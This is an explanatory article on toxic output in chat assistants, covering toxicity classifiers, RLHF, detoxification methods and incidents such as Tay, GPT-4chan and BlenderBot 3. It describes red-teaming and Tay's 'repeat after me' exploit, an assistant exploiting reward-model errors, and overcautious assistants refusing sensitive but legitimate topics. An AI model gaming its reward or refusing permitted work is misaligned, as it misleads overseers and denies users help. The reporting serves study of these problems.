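# Open chat assistants and the control of toxic output, from OpenAssistant to 2026

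## What toxic output is and how a chat assistant is made

A chat assistant is a program that replies to typed messages in ordinary language. It uses a language model, which assigns probabilities to pieces of text and writes by choosing one likely piece after another. OpenAI's ChatGPT made such programs familiar after its release in November 2022, and within months volunteers, universities and companies were building assistants that anyone could download. One of these projects, OpenAssistant, released its first public collection of conversations in April 2023. Over 13,500 volunteers contributed to it, according to OpenAssistant's *Dataset Card for OASST1*.

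Toxic output is text from a chat assistant that is hateful, abusive or threatening, or that is sexually explicit where that is unwanted. People also use "toxic" for several related problems, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

### Four things people call toxicity

Suppose a user types "My printer won't connect, you useless idiot. Fix it." This is abuse by the user. If the assistant replies with an insult, that is abuse by the assistant, the clearest case of toxic output. If a different user politely asks how to shoplift and gets a polite, well-organised answer, the assistant has helped with a harmful act. A last category is content that some people merely dislike, such as a crude joke or a harsh verdict on a politician.

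If an assistant's operator blocks every message containing an insult, the filter will block the message from the customer with the broken printer and let the shoplifter's through. Readers also disagree about where dislike becomes abuse. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people about comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*. LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had been harassed were more likely to flag a random comment as toxic.

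### What a toxicity score measures

Nobody can read millions of messages, so researchers and operators use classifiers, programs that sort text into categories. For years the standard one was the Perspective API, an online service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017 for moderating comments on websites. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and will probably drive somebody out of the conversation, a definition that much later research adopted.

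That definition suits a newspaper's comment section better than a conversation with a machine, and Jigsaw did not apply it strictly even to comments. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) points out that under the definition a comment must be both rude and likely to make people leave, but the people labelling the training data were told that either one was enough.

Detoxify is a free alternative that runs on the operator's own computer. The company Unitary trained its three models on comments that Jigsaw had released for public competitions. For those comments, up to ten people had each chosen between "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" and "not toxic". The page for Unitary's *unbiased-toxic-roberta*, one of the three models, has the full lists of categories, which overlap heavily with Perspective's:

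| Perspective API | Detoxify "original" | Detoxify "unbiased" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Toxicity | Toxic | Toxicity |
| Severe toxicity | Severe toxic | Severe toxicity |
| Profanity | Obscene | Obscene |
| Threat | Threat | Threat |
| Insult | Insult | Insult |
| Identity attack | Identity hate | Identity attack |
| Sexually explicit | (none) | Sexual explicit |

Detoxify's "multilingual" model covers seven languages. OpenAssistant's data release has a field for each of the seven "unbiased" scores beside every message.

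Both tools return a number between 0 and 1 for each category. The number is a classifier's estimate of how likely readers are to apply that label, not a measure of severity. In Google's *Get started with Perspective API*, a tutorial for programmers, a sample comment receives a toxicity score of 0.9. According to Perspective's documentation, a score of 0.8 for "You are an idiot" indicates that 8 out of 10 people would find the comment toxic. A GitHub user quoted this and asked whether Detoxify's scores measured how toxic a comment is, and was told that they are probabilities of a similar kind. A mild insult that everyone recognises can therefore score higher than a veiled threat that would frighten its target far more.

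Even reading the score as a probability is questionable. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) accepted this reading in *RealToxicityPrompts* because Jigsaw had calibrated the scores, meaning that it had adjusted them to match observed frequencies. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw normalised them against a dataset in which half the comments were toxic. If 0.8 is right for that dataset, four toxic comments get this score for every harmless one. On a service where one message in fifty is toxic, harmless messages are 49 times as common as toxic ones. If toxic and harmless messages there otherwise resemble those in the dataset, the odds drop from 4:1 to 4:49, and only about 7.5% of the messages scoring 0.8 would be toxic.

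The estimate can also be systematically wrong. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google rates People of Color and gays as "toxic"* reports a Perspective score of 32% for "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" and 3% when "a Black woman" is replaced with "a French man". Hartmann and colleagues cite an abusive Hindi word that scored 0.10 while its English equivalent scored 0.97. Unitary warns that its own Detoxify will probably mark a comment containing swearing as toxic even when the writer is joking or self-deprecating. Perspective's score doesn't reflect who is speaking to whom, so a slur can get the same score when its victim quotes it.

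Perspective is still running as of October 2026, but it is about to close. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw commits to keeping the service active until 31 December 2026 and offers no direct help with migration. It planned to stop taking new usage requests after February. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million pieces of text to keep some comparison with old results possible. Such comparisons were never fully reliable, because Jigsaw retrained the model without announcing every change. When other researchers rescored Gehman and colleagues' test prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%.

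### Why a base model can turn abusive

An assistant starts as a base model, a language model trained only to continue text. As Lambert (2026) describes in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, the model breaks text into tokens (words or chunks of words), predicts the next token from those before it, adds it to the text, and repeats. Training rewards accurate prediction of whatever people wrote, including the abuse some of them write on the web.

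Gehman and colleagues used Perspective to estimate that 4.3% of the documents in the web collection OpenAI used to train GPT-2 were toxic, compared with 2.1% in an open imitation of that collection. GPT-2's training text included at least 40,000 documents that users had shared on r/The_Donald, a forum to which Reddit had restricted access.

The researchers cut about 100,000 web sentences in half and had five base models continue each first half 25 times, for up to 20 tokens. GPT-3, a much larger successor to GPT-2, produced at least one toxic continuation for 87% of the toxic openings and 50% of the harmless ones. The chance that any single continuation is toxic is a good deal lower, because these figures count an opening if even one of its 25 continuations was toxic. The exact rates are also uncertain because they depend on the 2020 version of Perspective, which agreed with the researchers'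 own judgments on 80% of 100 GPT-2 outputs. The basic finding that harmless text can lead a base model to produce abuse, and that toxic text does so more often, does not depend on the exact rates.

### One rude message, three models

The message about the printer shows what each stage of training adds. (The replies to it described below are illustrations; the measurements are real.)

A base model treats the message as the beginning of a document. The most likely continuation might be a second complaint, good advice, or an answer from a forum where people insult each other, since insults on the web tend to appear together. Nothing in the model's training singles out the helpful continuation. RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* explains that a base model has markers for where a text begins and ends, and that developers add the conversation format, a template that separates user from assistant,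 in later training. Slides from a 2026 course at the University of Washington show a base model answering "What is 2+2?" with "Four", then a remark about differentiating it, then a passage in Chinese on the speed of light.

Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, trains the base model further on example requests and good replies, both written by people. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used about 13,000 prompts for this step when they turned GPT-3 into OpenAI's InstructGPT. A model trained this way would probably try to fix the printer, because its examples pair requests with helpful replies. How it handles the insult depends on whether the examples include rude users and how the writers replied to them.

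Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds training based on people's comparisons of replies. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* traces the method to problems that are hard to specify, and staying polite when provoked is surely one. Suppose the instruction-tuned model drafts three replies to the printer message: a rude retort, a lecture about politeness, and a suggestion to restart the router. People rank the drafts. Developers then use many such rankings to train a separate model, called a reward model, to give preferred replies higher scores. They then adjust the assistant so that high-scoring replies become more likely.

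The result depends on who ranks the answers and what they have been told to value. If they prefer answers that lecture the user, the assistant will learn to do that. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

RLHF alone did not reliably keep InstructGPT from producing toxic text. When the prompt asked for respectful text, InstructGPT generated about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when researchers asked for toxic text, its output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. Human raters found the version trained only with instruction tuning the least toxic, though Ouyang and colleagues suspected that it was writing very short or degenerate replies.

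A shoplifting example in the InstructGPT paper shows that output can be harmful without being rude. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, GPT-3 continued with a list of other questions, including one about getting away with murder. InstructGPT answered with tips such as wrapping food in foil and switching bar codes, because the researchers had prioritized helpfulness to the user in the training data. An assistant needs specific training to decline such requests.

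### Where an operator can step in

Developers can start controlling toxic output in the training data, by running a classifier over the text and removing what it flags before they train a model. Hartmann and colleagues name Google and DeepMind among those that did this with Perspective. Perspective flags African-American English and writing by LGBTQ+ people too often, so filtering with it removes a disproportionate share of this writing and leaves the model worse at understanding it. Few operators can afford to train a base model from scratch, so most control the data only by choosing the examples for instruction tuning.

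The next stage is training the assistant. Developers can write example replies that stay calm with abusive users, add refusals of dangerous requests, or have people rank insulting replies last. What the model learns is stored in its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so every copy of the model includes it.

An operator can also leave the model unchanged and use a separate classifier to check each user message, each reply, or both. The classifier is easy to add and to replace. A filter on user messages may well block the printer complaint, while a filter on replies lets the complaint through and blocks the assistant's reply only if it insults the user back. Neither filter will do much to stop shoplifting tips if it scores only rudeness.

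### Open weights, open source and hosted controls

Anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware, but the training data and code may remain secret. In 2024 the Open Source Initiative, which maintains a definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI. It also requires the code for preparing the data and for training and running the model, and enough detail about the data for others to recreate it. Meta has described its Llama models as open source, but critics dispute the label because the licence forbids some uses and Meta has not disclosed where the training data came from. Apertus, which a Swiss consortium released in September 2025, is one of the few recent models with open weights, data and code.

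Access to training data helps show where a model's abusive output comes from. OpenAI's collection for GPT-2 did not record web addresses, so Gehman and colleagues could trace its documents to particular forums only when the same documents appeared in the open imitation, and they could report only lower bounds.

For day-to-day control of toxic output, however, open-weight and open-source models leave an operator in the same position. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT, lists the safeguards around the company's hosted service: it reviewed customers' applications before they went live, provided filters for unsafe text, and monitored for misuse. These safeguards depend on traffic passing through the company's systems. When someone runs a downloaded model at home, no company can see the messages, block a reply, or close an account. The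 operator has to supply any safeguards beyond the restraint the model learned in training.

Operators can still send messages to an outside scoring service, and OpenAI offers a free one. They then depend on a classifier that the provider may withdraw, as Jigsaw is doing with Perspective, or change without renaming, as Hartmann and colleagues note. A downloaded copy of Detoxify doesn't change, but it also keeps its tendency to mistake friendly swearing for abuse.

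## Toxic chatbots and attempts to detoxify them, 2016 to 2022

Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and took it down within a day. Tay wrote like a cheerful young American woman. Its website carried the line "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", quoted in International Business Times UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Twitter users set about getting it to write racist and sexist messages. Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, apologised two days after the launch, Vanian reported in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (2016).

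According to The Johns Hopkins News-Letter's *Microsoft creates human like chatbot* (2016), anyone who tweeted "repeat after me" at Tay could make it post whatever came next. This feature involves no learning, and a programmer can remove it. But eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* describes Tay going from parroting users to having racially charged conversations of its own. This is harder to fix, because a bot that learns by imitating its users lets any organised group write part of its training data. It is hard to say how much of Tay's abusive output came from each weakness.

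In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Facebook researchers Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) argued from Tay's example that any public chatbot has to withstand people who are trying to break it. They cited a study in which people used almost 30 times as much profanity with the chatbot Cleverbot as with another person. Microsoft's next bot, Zo, avoided risky subjects, but this caused problems of its own. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) gives the example that Zo would discuss Christianity but not Islam.

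### Measuring how harmless text turns toxic

A language model can also produce abusive text when nobody is attacking it. Gehman and colleagues showed this by prompting models with the first halves of sentences from the web. They released the collection in 2020 as RealToxicityPrompts, which gave researchers a common way to measure the problem. The team drew 25,000 sentences from each quarter of Perspective's toxicity scale, since random sampling would have found few toxic ones. About 22,000 of the openings were toxic and 77,000 were harmless.

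They scored the models' continuations with two metrics. The expected maximum toxicity is the average of the highest score for each opening. The probability of toxicity is the share of openings with at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or more. For example, if a model's three continuations of one opening score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, and its three continuations of another score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4, its expected maximum toxicity is (0.7 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.55 and its probability of toxicity is 50%. With 25 continuations for each harmless opening, GPT-2 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a probability of toxicity of 48%. A model set to write in the style of Wikipedia still had a probability of toxicity of 44%.

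For 327 openings, every model Gehman and colleagues tested, including those they had tried to detoxify, produced at least one continuation scoring 0.9 or higher for toxicity. Many of these openings were themselves toxic. The innocuous ones tended to contain an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase, such as "full of".

The risk for a single continuation is much smaller than these percentages. If every harmless opening carried the same risk and each continuation were independent, a 2.7% risk per continuation would give a 50% chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25. Openings differ in risk, so the true average must be somewhat higher. Even 2.7% is high for a product. The Google paper *GLaM* (2021) says that one toxic suggestion in 100 would be very problematic for most applications.

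### Cleaner training text

The obvious remedy is to train on less toxic text. Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on about 150,000 of the least toxic documents in an open web collection, and its probability of producing toxic text from harmless openings fell from 48% to 23%. Forbidding a list of swearwords and slurs lowered it only to 43%, which suggests that most of the toxic continuations did not depend on those words.

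Filtering the data before a model is first trained reduces toxicity further, but it also makes the model worse at predicting text. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues trained several versions of a 1.4-billion-parameter model at DeepMind. For the strictest version, they discarded every document that Perspective scored above 0.05, which left 22% of the original collection. The probability of toxicity dropped from 44% to 17% on harmless openings but was still 41% on toxic ones. The filtered model also predicted ordinary text only about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size, and its accuracy at guessing the last word of a passage fell from 50.1% to 34.9%.

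Xu, Ju and colleagues point out another problem with using clean data for chatbots. Models often copy their input, so a chatbot trained without examples of abuse may repeat a user's insult back.

### Steering the model as it writes

Other researchers changed how the model picks its words instead of retraining it. The plug-and-play method, PPLM, uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal state at every step. Gehman and colleagues got the probability of toxicity down to 17% this way, but each continuation took 14 seconds instead of 0.2. Because PPLM was so slow, they drew 10 continuations per opening instead of 25, which makes the result look better. In *DExperts*, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) tested PPLM on a larger GPT-2 with all 25 continuations. It made almost no difference, with a probability of toxicity of 51.8% with PPLM and 52.0% without it.

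DExperts, their own method, uses two small helper models. Liu and colleagues trained an "expert" on comments that no annotator had called toxic and an "anti-expert" on comments that at least half had. At each step all three models give every possible next token a raw score, or logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing by the total. DExperts chooses the next token from

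softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻)),

where z stands for the main model's logits, z⁺ for the expert's, z⁻ for the anti-expert's, and α for the strength of the steering.

For example, a sentence might begin "You are such a" and have only two candidates for the next word, "moron" and "friend". The main model gives both a logit of 2, so each has a 50% probability. The expert gives "moron" a logit of 0 and "friend" a logit of 1, and the anti-expert does the reverse. With α = 1, the logit for "moron" becomes 2 + (0 − 1) = 1 and the logit for "friend" becomes 2 + (1 − 0) = 3. The probability of "moron" falls to e¹ / (e¹ + e³), or about 12%. With α = 2, the value Liu and colleagues used in their experiments, it would be under 2%.

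Subtracting one helper from the other matters because both learned from the same kind of web comment. The subtraction cancels what they share, such as the general style of comment sections, and leaves the difference between polite and abusive comments. Experiments on 10,000 harmless openings supported this explanation. The full method cut the probability of toxicity from 52.0% to 12.8%. When Liu and colleagues replaced the expert with the main model, the probability was 19.1% and the text was noticeably less fluent. When the expert wrote alone, the probability was 46.4%.

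DExperts matched the best earlier method with about 650 toxic comments and three minutes of training on one graphics processor. Because it works only on the main model's output probabilities, it also worked on a version of GPT-3 that Liu and colleagues could reach only through OpenAI's service. However, *UniDetox* (2025) reports that the results of DExperts vary considerably from one model to another.

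Human judges found DExperts' text less toxic than GPT-2's, but by a smaller margin than Perspective's scores would suggest. In paired comparisons, they rated DExperts' text as less toxic 10% more often than they did GPT-2's. Most single continuations of harmless prompts are probably inoffensive whichever model writes them, so the judges would have seen no difference in toxicity in many pairs.

### Safety built into a conversation

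Asking a model to continue a sentence is a poor imitation of a conversation, in which a user can keep pushing for 10 minutes. Xu, Ju and colleagues therefore paid crowdworkers to try to make chatbots say something offensive in conversation. They collected 5,784 dialogues containing 78,874 messages. Annotators marked about 40% of the messages as offensive, and the bots had written a third of those. At first many workers just swore at the bot, which existing classifiers caught easily. Open-ended questions about sensitive subjects worked better, and workers became more successful as a conversation went on and they learned the bot's weaknesses.

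The researchers used the dialogues to train a classifier that reads a message together with the conversation before it. They used it to check both users' messages to BlenderBot, Facebook's 2.7-billion-parameter chatbot, and the bot's replies. If the classifier flagged either, the bot changed the subject. When a user said he made fun of old people because they were gross, the original BlenderBot agreed, while the protected version offered to talk about the singer Gary Numan.

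They also tried to build the same behaviour into the model itself. They ran a classifier over the training conversations, and wherever it flagged a message, they replaced the reply with a change of subject, so the model learned to change the subject without a classifier. They had open releases in mind, because anyone who downloads an open model can ignore or remove a separate filter.

The table's safety figures come from human judgments of replies in 180 adversarial dialogues. For the last column, raters read ordinary conversations with two bots and chose the one they would rather talk to for a long time.

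| Version of BlenderBot | Safe replies | Preferred to the original |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 55.0% | – |
| Safety built in by training | 75.6% | 46% |
| Classifier for sensitive topics | 73.3% | 37% |
| General safety classifier | 87.2% | 45% |
| Classifier trained on the adversarial dialogues | 94.4% | 47% |
| Adversarial and topic classifiers together | 96.6% | 51% |

Only the topic classifier on its own made the bot significantly less engaging. It steered the bot away from politics, religion, drugs, medical advice and sex, and was triggered about three times as often as the general safety classifier. The wording of the evasive reply also mattered. A built-in apology for not knowing what to say won only 40% of comparisons with the original, also a significant loss.

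Xu, Ju and colleagues concluded that a chatbot can be both safe and engaging. That holds for friendly chat, but their engagement test provides little evidence about users who raise difficult subjects in good faith. In the friendly conversations that the raters judged, the adversarially trained classifier changed the subject only 0.3% of the time. On conversations from Reddit, the model with built-in safety changed the subject in 66% of its replies, and nobody rated how engaging those replies were. The 94.4% figure is probably too high, because the researchers collected the test dialogues in the same way as the classifier's training data.

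### What the scores missed

By 2021 researchers could reduce toxicity scores almost to zero. When Welbl and colleagues combined their strictest data filter with a second classifier that chose among up to four drafts, the probability of toxicity on harmless prompts fell from 44% to 1%. Human raters confirmed that the methods reduced toxicity, but they disagreed with many of the high scores that remained. After the strongest treatments, most of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 were false alarms, so lowering the scores further may not remove much more real abuse.

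The mistakes also affected some groups more than others. Among the most strictly filtered model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Filtering made the model worse at predicting every kind of text. The decline was larger for text about actresses than for text about actors, and larger for text about minority ethnic groups than for text about European Americans. It was largest for text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted better than text about any other ethnic group in the test.

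Ordinary measures of model quality can miss such damage. The usual measure is loss, which is how badly a model predicts real text, averaged over the tokens. Welbl and colleagues proved that if a filter on a model's output accepts any given text with probability at least ε, it can't raise the loss on a text of n tokens by more than −(ln ε)/n per token. For example, a filter that threw away 99 of every 100 drafts about women would raise the loss on a 100-token text about women by at most 0.046 per token, compared with a normal loss of about 2.4 for their model.

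Xu, Pathak and colleagues at Berkeley and the University of Washington focused on dialect. They took tweets in African-American English and equivalent tweets in White-aligned English, and measured each detoxified model's perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns a text lower probability. The original GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on the African-American versions. With GeDi, another steering method, the ratio rose to almost 400 at an extreme setting, and milder settings showed the same pattern. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless White-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned a minority identity.

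Crowdworkers also judged every detoxified model more likely to drift off topic when the opening was in African-American English. With those openings, they rated GeDi's text as more on topic than GPT-2's only half as often as they did with White-aligned openings.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues traced the problem to the labelled comments behind all these methods. Annotators who don't know African-American English often mistake it for abuse, and much real abuse mentions the minority it targets, so a classifier learns to treat both the dialect and mentions of minorities as signs of abuse. If that is right, the harm comes from the data and better labels should reduce it. Welbl and colleagues also did not think the trade-off was inevitable, but neither team had a classifier good enough to show that it could be avoided.

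### The same problem in 2026

Later base models still produce toxic text after harmless openings. *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows this for Mistral-7B, an open-weight model from 2023. To reduce the toxicity, the researchers edit the model's hidden state, the list of numbers from which it computes its next token. They look for the directions in which a small change most affects the probability of toxic tokens, then remove part of the hidden state's component along those directions. The new state is h − βPh, where h is the old state, P picks out that component, and β sets how much of it to remove. The average toxicity score fell by 38% for Mistral-7B and by 34% for an instruction-tuned version, so much of the toxicity remained.

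Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, instead alter the numbers that represent the user's words. Their program tries small random changes, checks which ones lead to less toxic continuations, and moves in that direction for a few steps. They tested it on base versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 2 because models without safety training are more likely to produce abuse. The results are therefore little evidence of how well the method works on finished assistants.

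Both 2026 papers measure success with automatic classifiers, so Welbl and colleagues' warning about false alarms still applies. Saglam and Kalogerias also had to rerun every older method they compared with their own because Perspective's scores change over time, and nobody will be able to do this once Perspective closes.

### Three releases of 2022

In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning YouTuber who later co-founded OpenAssistant, released GPT-4chan, a model he had made toxic on purpose. He had taken GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, and trained it further on more than three years of posts from 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board, a forum notorious for racism. He then used bots running the model to post more than 30,000 messages on the same board without telling readers that they were bots. Kilcher also put the model on the sharing site Hugging Face, which first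 restricted downloads and then blocked them.

It was no surprise that such training produces an abusive model. Gehman and colleagues had trained GPT-2 on toxic documents for comparison, and its probability of toxicity on harmless openings rose from 48% to 77%. DExperts also uses a toxic model, its anti-expert, to make another model's output less toxic. The dispute over GPT-4chan was mainly about what Kilcher did with it.

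Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University organised an open letter condemning the project, which more than 300 people signed. The signatories accepted that there can be good scientific reasons to train a model on toxic text, for instance to detect it, but objected that Kilcher had released his bots on unsuspecting people without any such justification. Kilcher called the project a prank and asked his critics for one concrete case of harm. He argued that the board was already so toxic that his bots hardly changed it. This is a fair point about the board's regular readers, but they still hadn't consented to the bots, and others might use a downloaded copy of the model somewhere less toxic.

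Meta, formerly Facebook, opened BlenderBot 3 to the American public in August 2022. With 175 billion parameters, it was about 65 times the size of the BlenderBot that Xu, Ju and colleagues had tested. It could search the web, and Meta wanted to use feedback from users to improve it. With Tay's example in mind, the company's researchers had worked on ways to recognise trolls and discount what they taught the bot. Within days, journalists nonetheless got it to voice antisemitic conspiracy theories and claim that Donald Trump was still president.

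Meta kept the demonstration online and reported that users had flagged 0.11% of its replies as inappropriate, or about one in 900. Users don't flag everything that offends them, so the true rate was probably higher. Even at the reported rate, which was well below the one in 100 that Google's researchers had thought unacceptable, there were enough inappropriate replies to draw a week of news coverage.

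Meta put its next public model, Galactica, online on 15 November 2022. The model was trained on scientific papers and textbooks, and Meta promised that it would summarise research and write encyclopedia articles. Users found that it wrote just as confidently about nonsense, such as the benefits of eating crushed glass, and that it could produce racist text in the same scholarly tone. Its safeguards also blocked legitimate subjects. Willie Agnew, a researcher at the University of Washington, reported that it would not write about queer theory, racism or AIDS. Meta withdrew the demonstration on 17 November but left the model's weights available for download.

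## How ChatGPT and its forerunners were trained to avoid toxic replies, 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 without a paper explaining how it had trained the model. It said it had used the same method as for InstructGPT, which it had described in detail in March. Anthropic and DeepMind had no public chatbot that year, but they published more than OpenAI did about training an assistant against abuse.

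### How rankings become a reward

InstructGPT's training began with instruction tuning. Contractors wrote most of the prompts for this stage because customers rarely gave GPT-3 direct instructions. For the later stages, OpenAI took most of the prompts from customers who had tried earlier versions of InstructGPT on its website.

For the second stage, the contractors ranked between four and nine replies to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine replies contains 36 pairs, and the reward model learned from all of them. If r_w is the score of the reply that the contractor preferred and r_l the score of the other, training tries to make this loss small:

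−log σ(r_w − r_l), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

The function σ turns the difference in scores into the estimated probability that a person would prefer the first reply. Suppose the reward model scores a polite answer to the printer complaint at 1.2 and a rude retort at 0.2. The difference is 1, so the estimated probability that a person would prefer the polite answer is 73%. If the contractor did prefer it, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the contractor preferred the retort, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31, and training pushes the two scores in the opposite direction, almost three times as hard.

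Only the difference between scores matters, so adding 5 to every score would change nothing. OpenAI shifted the scores so that replies written by its contractors averaged zero. Ouyang and colleagues also trained reward models on the choices of some of the contractors. The models predicted 72% of those contractors' choices and 70% of the other contractors' choices. Since the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, a reward model could hardly have done much better.

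The third stage needs no new human judgments. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the assistant towards replies that the reward model scores highly. The danger is that the assistant will drift towards odd text that the reward model happens to overrate. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty from the score:

r − β log(π_RL / π_SFT).

Here r is the reward model's score, π_RL is the probability of the reply under the assistant in training, π_SFT is its probability under the instruction-tuned model from the first stage, and β sets the strength of the penalty. OpenAI used β = 0.02. A reply that is no more likely than before incurs no penalty. If training has doubled the probability of every token in a 100-token reply, the logarithm is 100 × log 2, or about 69, and the penalty is about 1.4, which more than cancels the polite answer's score of 1.2. The average of the logarithm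 over the assistant's replies is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, so researchers usually call this term the KL penalty.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested how soon such drift sets in. They split their human comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half, then trained an assistant against one reward model and scored its replies with the other. The two models agreed at first, but after about 150,000 training samples the one used in training gave noticeably higher scores, probably because the assistant was exploiting its mistakes. The team's KL penalty was a twentieth as strong as OpenAI's, and they thought it might be unnecessary.

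### A reward model that saw little abuse

OpenAI's method made the model much more useful. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's replies to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred the replies of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Applying the method to the largest version took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

The gain on toxicity was much smaller, and the 25% reduction appeared only when the prompt asked for respectful text. People also rated continuations of 1,729 openings from RealToxicityPrompts, and their ratings showed the same pattern as Perspective's scores.

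The training data may be one reason. Most of the prompts used to train the reward model were customers' ordinary tasks, such as writing stories or brainstorming. OpenAI asked contractors to flag sexual or violent content and attacks on protected groups, but these were too rare in customers' tasks to show significant differences between models. The reward model was probably trained on few pairs in which only one reply was abusive. Helpfulness also came first in training, but the contractors put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so OpenAI partly judged the model by priorities it had not used in training.

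Ouyang and colleagues were considering training the model to refuse some requests. They expected different applications to need different limits, so operators should be able to adjust what the model refuses. They also warned that a model might over-generalise and refuse harmless requests, and Anthropic's researchers were already seeing a similar problem.

### Paying people to provoke harm

Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, set out to collect the comparisons that OpenAI's data lacked. Its crowdworkers chatted mostly with 52-billion-parameter models. At each turn they picked one of two possible replies, and the conversation continued from there.

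In one kind of conversation, the crowdworkers asked for help with any task they liked and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the other, they red-teamed the model, which means they tested it by trying to make it use toxic language or help with something harmful, such as planning a bank robbery. In these conversations they picked the more harmful reply, and the reward model learned to score the less harmful one higher.

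Bai and colleagues left the crowdworkers to decide for themselves what was helpful or harmful. When they later compared their own judgments with the crowdworkers', the two agreed only about 63% of the time, where coin-flipping would give 50%. They collected the data in three batches, each with better models than the last:

| Models in the conversations | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
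| --- | --- | --- |
| First model, before RLHF | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| First model, showing the best of several drafts | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Models trained with RLHF | 22,000 | 0 |

Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted from the start. A reward model trained only on helpfulness data did much worse than chance at picking the less harmful reply, and one trained only on red-teaming data did much worse than chance at picking the more helpful one. When someone asks for help with a bank robbery, for example, the reply with the better plan is both more helpful and more harmful. Training one reward model on both kinds of data largely solved this problem, and larger models did better on both.

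Many early assistants trained against these reward models gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive. They would recommend therapy to a user who expressed any displeasure.

Bai and colleagues blamed this partly on how easy it is to refuse. An assistant can score very well on red-teaming prompts just by recognising harmful requests and replying "I can't answer that", which takes much less skill than being helpful. Training had therefore pushed the harmlessness scores close to their maximum while the helpfulness scores could still improve.

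They also blamed their own data collection. The crowdworkers always continued from the worse reply, so in later turns the reward model was comparing replies in conversations that had already gone wrong. It learned what to avoid, but the data had few examples of a very good answer to someone with bad intentions. Such an answer might explain what is wrong with the request and try to talk the person out of it, which the team called "hostage negotiation". Taking 42,000 of the 44,000 red-teaming comparisons from the weakest model probably made the problem worse.

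The team partly fixed the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in the last stage of training. They advised others to have crowdworkers pick the best reply instead of the worst. But in an early trial, crowdworkers asked to provoke harmful replies and also pick the least harmful one got confused and often made errors. OpenAI's much later safe-completions method is also meant to replace flat refusals with more useful replies.

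Part of the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness came from how Anthropic had collected its data, but better data could not remove it entirely, because a useful robbery plan cannot be harmless. The final assistant was much less harmful than one trained only to be helpful, and its larger versions did better on most standard tests after RLHF than before. Smaller models did worse, which was a problem for anyone planning to build an assistant on a small budget.

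### Sparrow's separate rules

"Harmful" is a broad term, and when crowdworkers disagree about what it means, their judgements give a reward model inconsistent training data. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) replaced the general idea with 23 short rules for Sparrow, a DeepMind assistant that used Google searches to help answer factual questions. Separate rules forbade threatening statements, stereotypes, and claims to have feelings or religious beliefs. The team avoided "toxicity" as a category because earlier researchers had found the word ambiguous.

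Each participant in a red-teaming conversation saw one rule, tried to make Sparrow break it, and then judged whether Sparrow had. The team used these judgments to train a rule model, which estimates the probability that Sparrow broke a given rule in a conversation. In RLHF, Sparrow's reward combined the rule model's estimates with the score from an ordinary reward model trained on people's preferences. When the team left the rules out, people liked the resulting assistant's replies much better than the untrained version's, but the assistant also broke the rules more often.

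At the time of use, Sparrow drafted eight replies, four of them with search results, and showed the one with the highest combined score:

e^p / (e^p + e^a) × (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ)^(1/n).

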